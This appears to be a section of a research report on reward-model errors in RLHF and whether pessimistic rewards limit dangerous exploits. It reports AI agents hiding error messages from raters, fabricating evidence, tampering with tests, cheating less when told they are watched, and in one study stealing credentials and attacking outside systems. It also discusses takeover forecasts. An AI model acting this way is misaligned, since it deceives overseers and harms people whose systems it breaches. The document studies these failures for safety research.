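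Who wrote the prompt may also matter. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people favor agreement most when judging answers to their own prompts. The team can have both the prompt's writer and an outsider judge the same answers. *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (2025) used a related design, collecting ratings of stylistic similarity from both participants in a conversation and outsiders. A gap between the two groups doesn't prove that prompt writers are biased, because they also know better what they wanted.

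Raters can also judge advice after seeing its outcome. In *RLHS* (2025), a user acts on a chatbot's advice, for instance by buying a product, and a simulator shows whether the product met the user's needs. Raters give feedback only after seeing this, so they don't have to guess the outcome, but the simulator can be wrong too.

A change in raters' choices under new conditions shows that the conditions matter, but not which set of choices is better. For example, raters warned about padding may mark down useful detail. Even if raters' choices stay the same, they may share a belief that more time or better tools don't change.

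### Planting a known bias

A team can also test its own training process by creating labels with a bias of known size. It takes a gold model's scores, adds b points for each unit of length, and samples choices from the resulting Bradley–Terry probabilities. It then trains a reward model as usual and uses matched pairs to measure how many points a unit of padding adds to the reward model's score.

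In the earlier example of scarce data and long answers, a reward model that measured quality imperfectly gave length a weight of 0.15, even though raters cared only about quality. If the fit behaves like a linear regression, the estimated weight on length will be the raters' actual weight plus 0.15. Planted weights of 0, 0.25 and 0.5 would then be estimated as 0.15, 0.40 and 0.65.

Suppose the reward model trained on real labels has a weight of 0.40 on length. The calibration suggests that the raters contribute about 0.25 of this and the reward model's error in estimating quality contributes the other 0.15. The team can test this split by collecting more comparisons. If these reduced the variance of that error from 0.91 to 0.3, the error's contribution would fall to about 0.07 and the total weight to about 0.32, while the raters' contribution would stay at about 0.25. Whether the raters'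 contribution is a bias depends on how much weight length deserves.

Planted labels can also test the diagnosis itself. One colleague prepares a large dataset with a planted bias and a small one without it, and another, who doesn't know which is which, runs the other tests on both. If the second colleague can't identify the cause in these simple cases, the team shouldn't trust a diagnosis of real data based on the same tests.

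The main weakness is that real biases may be harder to learn than a fixed bonus for length. For example, raters may prefer long answers only when they are tired or don't know the topic. The gold model may also resemble the reward model more than people do, which would make the training process look more accurate than it is.

### Matching results to causes

| Likely cause | Exploit as ordinary comparisons increase | Original raters on matched pairs | Exploit with a larger reward model |
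|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | Keeps fading | Reject it | May fade |
| Limited model class | Levels off | Reject it | Fades |
| Biased raters | Levels off or grows | Endorse it, but a trusted reference rejects it | Stays or grows |
| Mixture | Fades partway | Endorse it more weakly than the reward model does | May fade partway |

If raters reject the exploit but it still levels off, the cause may be a gap in the data's coverage rather than a limited model class. Adding correctly labeled matched pairs would fix only the coverage gap.

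If data is scarce, the team should collect more comparisons, preferably ones that include the exploit. If the model class is too limited, the team should use a larger or more flexible reward model. If the raters are biased, the team should change their instructions or tools, find other raters or penalize the exploit directly before paying for more labels. If there are several causes, including rater bias, the team should correct the labels first, because biased raters would put the same bias into any new examples.

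### A weak bias without counterexamples

The hardest mixture to recognize is a slight rater bias that the reward model exaggerates. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) describes how this can happen with sycophancy. If most preferred answers in the training data agree with the user, the reward model may learn to reward agreement itself.

Suppose raters give an answer 2 points for being correct and 0.2 for agreeing with the user, but agreement is actually worth nothing. In every training pair the user is right, so one answer is both correct and agreeing and the other is neither. Raters choose the first answer 90% of the time, so training fits the reward model's weights on correctness and agreement to sum to 2.2. If both weights start at zero, training raises them equally, to 1.1 each. The reward model then scores agreeing with a wrong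 user the same as correcting them, although raters would choose the agreeing answer only 14% of the time.

The result of the relabeling test depends on which pairs are relabeled. On matters of opinion, where neither answer is wrong, raters choose the answer that agrees with the user 55% of the time, which looks like rater bias, but when the user is wrong they reject that answer, which looks like a mislearned reward. Both causes contribute, with raters accounting for 0.2 of the 1.1 points and missing counterexamples for 0.9.

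The team should compare score gaps as well as which answer wins, because even a reward model with the right weight of 0.2 would favor agreement on every opinion pair. Converted to probabilities, the gaps give the flawed reward model a 75% chance of choosing the agreeing answer, compared with 55% for the raters, so the model exaggerates the raters' preference. With about 200 comparisons in which the user is wrong, the team could estimate the agreement weight with a standard error of 0.1. Removing the remaining 0.2, which comes from the raters, would require better labels.

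### Tasks with no trusted reference

For open-ended advice or creative writing, experts may disagree, and there may be no correct answer to check against. The team can still find out whether the reward model departs from its raters' judgments, but not whether those judgments are right.

One way to test raters is to create quality differences on purpose. For example, a team could remove an important warning from an answer and check whether its raters notice. *JudgmentBench* (2026) created such differences and found that people recovered the intended order better by comparing outputs than by scoring them against expert-written rubrics. Comparisons took a median of 1.9 minutes, against 4.7 for rubric scoring. The method works only for flaws that the team already knows how to create.

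Consistency checks help find judgments that reflect little or no real preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* recommends repeating questions, rewording them and changing the order of answers. For 18.6% of prompts in its data, excluding the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on whether content was harmful. But a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" would pass these checks, and the labels would train the wrong reward if the designers meant "emotionally supportive". The designers have to decide which meaning they want before anyone can tell whether the labels are biased.

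## Whether pessimism reaches the errors that matter for safety

Padded answers and overused lists are mostly a nuisance. People concerned with AI safety worry about worse outcomes, such as a model that persuades its overseers that faulty work is sound, or one that breaks into other people's computers to finish a task. Researchers disagree about which reward errors could lead to such harm and whether a confidence bound would flag them. A bound lowers the reward for responses that the training data poorly support, so whether it helps depends largely on whether dangerous behavior differs noticeably from that data.

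### The case that dangerous plans are novel

Many of the worst things an AI system could do are unprecedented. Nobody can list them all in advance, but a system that avoids unprecedented actions would still avoid them.

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, proved a version of this for an idealized agent. The agent considers many world-models, or hypotheses about how actions lead to observations and rewards, and updates their probabilities on new evidence. Before each action, it takes the most probable world-models until their combined probability reaches a threshold β. It then chooses the plan whose worst-case expected reward across these models is highest. It can also let a mentor, such as a person, choose the action, and is more likely to do so when the mentor might earn much more reward than the agent's own worst case.

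Take any event E that has never happened. The proof that the agent will probably not cause it has four steps:

1. The agent's hypotheses include a twin of the true world-model. The twin makes the same predictions until E happens, and then predicts zero reward forever.
2. Until E happens, both models fit the evidence equally well, so no observation can make the twin less probable relative to the true model.
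3. If β is close enough to 1, the worst case therefore always includes the twin.
4. Any plan that immediately causes E then has a worst-case value of zero. The agent chooses another plan, or asks the mentor if every plan is worth zero.

The probability that the agent ever causes E for the first time is at most (1 − β)/(c × w), where w is the initial probability of the true world-model and c is the twin's initial probability divided by w. If w is 0.5 and c is 0.001, β must be 0.999995 to bring this bound down to 1%.

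Unlike the standard errors in earlier examples, the doubt about E doesn't shrink as data accumulate, because one of the agent's hypotheses is that E is a disaster. The developer who assumed only that rewards were continuous and bounded stayed near one page for a similar reason, while the developer who fitted a straight line had no hypothesis under which longer answers turned out badly. An ensemble of five reward models contains only five hypotheses, and nothing ensures that any of them gives a low score to an untested disaster.

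Cohen and Hutter also argue informally that pessimism would discourage an agent from seizing control of its own reward. The agent might consider both the hypothesis that its reward is whatever number someone types at a certain keyboard and the hypothesis that its reward is how satisfied its operators are. Taking over the keyboard would earn a lot of reward under the first hypothesis but little under the second, so a pessimistic agent would leave the keyboard alone. But an answer that satisfies the operators by misleading them does well under both hypotheses, so this argument does not show that pessimism would discourage such answers.

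### What the guarantee assumes and costs

The theorem assumes that the true world-model is among the agent's hypotheses. A large enough set of hypotheses makes this a safe assumption, but running the agent would then be computationally intractable. Developers also have to trust the mentor not to cause the disaster.

The theorem applies to good events as well as bad ones. An agent cautious enough to avoid an unprecedented disaster would also avoid an unprecedented medical treatment if the two events' twins were equally probable. The mentor would have to try the treatment first.

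Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor and asks for help less and less often, but they can't say how long this takes. In a toy example, a mentor flips a coin to choose between an action worth 1 and another worth 0.5, and the agent learns to choose the better one more than half the time. For complex tasks, they offer only an informal argument that the agent would outperform people. They also cite an experiment by Gaskett (2003) in which a more extreme form of pessimism did more harm than good.

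There is also a gap between this agent and a language model trained with a pessimistic reward. The agent considers the worst case before every action. The language model doesn't, because its developers use the confidence bound only during training. How it behaves in situations that training never covered depends on how it generalizes. (*Pessimism's Paradox* raised a related concern, that a cautious first stage of training may not protect a policy in an incautious second stage.)

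### Wrong answers that raters accept

The case against relying on pessimism is that some harmful behavior is common in the data, and raters approve of it because they can't see what is wrong with it.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* set out to show that training makes this worse. In 2024, its researchers trained two 7-billion-parameter models, one to answer questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens and one to write programs. They paid 35 freelancers and 10 students to judge whether the outputs were correct, allowing three minutes per answer and ten per program.

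| Task and training reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model fitted to judgments of similar answers | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model fitted to general preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. In a control experiment that rewarded actual correctness, the outputs became more accurate, and the wrong ones misled people far less often.

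Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found bugs in the training setup, so the increases in the table are weak evidence that RLHF itself makes wrong answers more convincing. The control may have had similar problems.

The acceptance rates from before RLHF don't depend on the disputed training, and they are already a problem for pessimism. People with limited time accepted between 30% and 47% of wrong outputs. The question-answering model was also fabricating evidence before RLHF, though often less convincingly than afterward. With many comparisons of such answers, a reward model could learn very precisely that raters like them, and a confidence bound would then provide almost no protection.

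### What unlimited feedback leaves hidden

More careful raters wouldn't solve the problem if they never saw the evidence. Lang and colleagues assume that raters judge an outcome by its expected reward given what they can see, and give the example of an AI agent that can hide error messages.

Suppose the installation in that example succeeds half the time. Success is worth 4 points, a visible error −2, a hidden failure −4, and skipping the installation 0. Trying the installation and reporting any error is then worth 1 point on average, while trying it and hiding any error is worth 0.

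A rater who sees a log with no message about the installation thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent hid a failure and a 90% chance that it skipped the installation, so the rater values that log at 0.1 × (−4) = −0.4. Hiding errors appears to be worth 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × (−0.4) = 1.8, so training favors it over honest reporting. As raters see more such logs, the estimate for them converges to −0.4, even though a hidden failure is really worth −4. Training would favor honest reporting only if raters thought a hidden failure was more likely than not.

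Lang and colleagues prove a general version of this for cases where what happened fully determines what the rater sees. If no truly optimal policy looks best to raters, then any policy that does look best must either lead raters to overestimate its results more than an optimal policy would, or sacrifice real reward to keep raters from underestimating them, or both. An agent sacrifices reward in this way when it prints a long log that the user doesn't want to prove that an installation worked.

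A different kind of pessimism could help here. A developer who knew the rater's beliefs would learn from the choices only that

0.1 × (value of a hidden failure) + 0.9 × (value of skipping) = −0.4.

If rewards can lie anywhere between −10 and 10, a hidden failure could have any value in that range. A developer who planned for the worst would therefore not let the agent hide errors. Unlimited comparisons wouldn't remove this uncertainty, because the rater never sees the failure.

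Lang and colleagues suggest research on acting conservatively under this kind of uncertainty, but they did not test that approach. In their small experiments, accounting for the rater's limited view produced the best policy in three of four cases where standard RLHF had failed. But the method used the simulated rater's exact beliefs, which a developer would not know for real people.

### Graders with nothing to estimate

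For programming and other tasks with checkable results, developers often replace the reward model with automated tests. These tests aren't learned from preference data, so any error in them is misspecification, as with ROUGE, and five copies of the same tests would always agree.

Under the programming reward in the table above, a program earned full reward by passing the two simplest tests for its problem, although each problem had 34 tests on average. One program from the trained model passed every test its human evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of it, and people could more easily see that it was wrong.

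Current models exploit graders in more direct ways. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2026) describes agents that write expected answers into their code or tamper with the tests. Some reason explicitly about fooling the grader, sometimes even while referring to instructions that forbid it.

Rewarding this behavior can also change how a model acts outside the original tasks. In November 2025, Anthropic published a study by MacDiarmid and colleagues of reward hacking in production training. As *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) summarizes it, models that learned to cheat could become broadly misaligned, reasoning about undesirable goals, cooperating with malicious actors and trying to subvert oversight.

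Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, repeated the idea on a larger scale at Anthropic. They trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 production environments they knew were hackable. In later simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, stole credentials and attacked outside companies' systems to get an answer key. The model never made an unauthorized attack before this training. Where there was no clear grader, the trained model seemed aligned, and the researchers found no evidence of self-preservation or of seeking reward beyond the current task.

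A confidence bound would have had little effect at either stage. During training, the score for cheating was certain, so there was no uncertainty to penalize. The attacks came later, in simulations outside training, so the training reward could not penalize them.

Whether reward hacking leads to broader misalignment also depends on how developers describe it to the model. *Shallow Beliefs* found that a model still became misaligned even when it was first trained on documents describing reward hacking as a useful way to find vulnerabilities. But telling the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable prevented the broader misalignment, though the model still hacked.

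### Christiano's warning

In November 2026, Paul Christiano, who helped invent RLHF and had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He argued, according to *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that the models are learning to game the grading. By a takeover, according to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he means that AI systems would pursue their own goals and an individual could no more stop them than stop the US military. In an interview published that month, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he put the risk at about 10% for the next year.

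These are one expert's forecasts, not measurements of how well any safeguard works. The first part of the argument is well supported, since models do exploit graders. The experiment by Qi, Wright and colleagues also supports the claim that rewarding cheating can lead to serious misconduct, but its model seems to have pursued a high score on the current task rather than lasting control.

A takeover would be unprecedented, so Cohen and Hutter's theorem covers it. But steps that could lead to one, such as stealing credentials or evading a monitor, may already have precedents. Once an agent has taken such a step without losing reward, the evidence rules out the twin hypothesis for that step, and the theorem no longer covers repeats of it.

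### Rare failures and common ones

If pessimism works mainly on unfamiliar behavior, it should help most with failures that were rare before optimization or in the feedback. The table sorts the reported failures by how common they were.

| Failure | How common | Would a confidence bound flag it? |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish and repeated prompts, in the tests by Bukharin and colleagues | Rare | Probably, since reward models disagreed, though the search favored disagreement |
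| Fabricated evidence for wrong answers | Common | Unlikely |
| Sycophancy after the GPT-4o update | Probably common | Unlikely, given so many user ratings |
| Cheating on automated tests | Varies by model | No |
| Break-ins during security tests | Rare | Only if it distinguishes real targets from simulated ones |

The failures that a bound would most easily catch are also the easiest for people to notice. The break-ins, the most serious failures in the table, support both sides. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts that found four incidents in which Claude models gained access to real outside systems, so the behavior was extremely rare. Anthropic also says that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe.

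However, all four incidents happened in security tests, where breaking into systems is often the assignment. The models had been falsely told that they were in a simulation with no internet access. An uncertainty measure that compared only the commands would have rated them as familiar. To flag the incidents, it would have had to treat evidence that the target was real as an important difference.

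Cheating on tests is rare in some models but common in others. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports an evaluation by the security firm Gray Swan with 25 scenarios, each repeated five times. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. A developer who trained Gemini 3.8 Flash further would be starting from a model in which this exploit is already common.

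Low rates of cheating can also be misleading. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) found that one line telling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 that the environment was measuring its behavior reduced cheating from 34% to 7%. The author calls the result tentative, and it comes from a single environment. The same line reduced the previous version's rate only from 57% to 53%.

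### Limiting exploits while improving supervision

An intermediate view is that pessimism limits how much optimization can exploit any error, but developers also need better supervision. The bounds for a fixed proxy support the first claim, because a cap on how much more likely a response can become limits exploitation regardless of what caused the error.

In this example, a model can't solve a programming task honestly. Before optimization, it cheats the tests in one attempt in 1,000 and earns a reward of 1, while all other attempts earn 0. The table shows how often the model cheats undetected after optimization under an ordinary KL penalty of strength 0.1, and the highest rate possible if no response could become more than ten times as likely as before. In the second row, better tests catch 90% of the cheating.

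| Tests | KL penalty | Tenfold cap |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 96% | 1% |
| Better | 69% | 0.1% |

Better tests alone aren't enough here, because strong optimization finds the cheating that remains. The cap limits the damage with either set of tests.

However, the cap would also limit honest solutions. If the model solved the task honestly once in 1,000 attempts, the cap would keep honest solutions at 1% or less. Many developers would not accept this limit, because they use reinforcement learning on hard tasks to make rare successes common.

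The cap also does little about common errors. If half of all attempts cheated, undetected cheating would start at 5% even with the better tests, and could grow to half of the output. For such errors, developers need tests that catch nearly everything, or raters with the time and information to see what went wrong.

According to Patel, Christiano expects that fixing reward hacks and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models, but he doesn't think any single current approach has a better than even chance of keeping superintelligence under control.

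### An experiment that could decide

A direct test would need two exploits on tasks whose correct answers the researchers know but the training reward doesn't use. The starting model should produce one exploit often and the other almost never, and the raters or automated tests should approve of both. Researchers would then train copies of the model with

- an ordinary reward
- a pessimistic reward, such as the minimum of an ensemble
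- an ordinary reward and a cap on how far the policy can move
- better supervision, such as more time for raters or more thorough tests
- better supervision together with the pessimistic reward or the cap

Researchers should compare the copies at the same level of honest performance, since a copy that has barely learned anything will also exploit little. They should also check whether, before training began, the ensemble was more uncertain about each exploit than about good answers. Detecting a fall from 50% to 40% in how often people accept wrong answers would take about 400 independent judgments per group.

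If the pessimistic reward reduced only the rare exploit, this would support the view that confidence bounds miss errors that raters approve. Reducing the common exploit too would challenge that view. The cap should slow both exploits, but it should help much less than better supervision against the common one.

Finally, the researchers should put each copy in simulations like those of Qi, Wright and colleagues, where a model can attack outside systems to raise its score. The simulations should contain no hint that they are tests, because one such hint affected Fable 5.2. Fewer attacks after pessimistic training would be the first direct evidence that caution about rewards carries over to situations the reward never scored.
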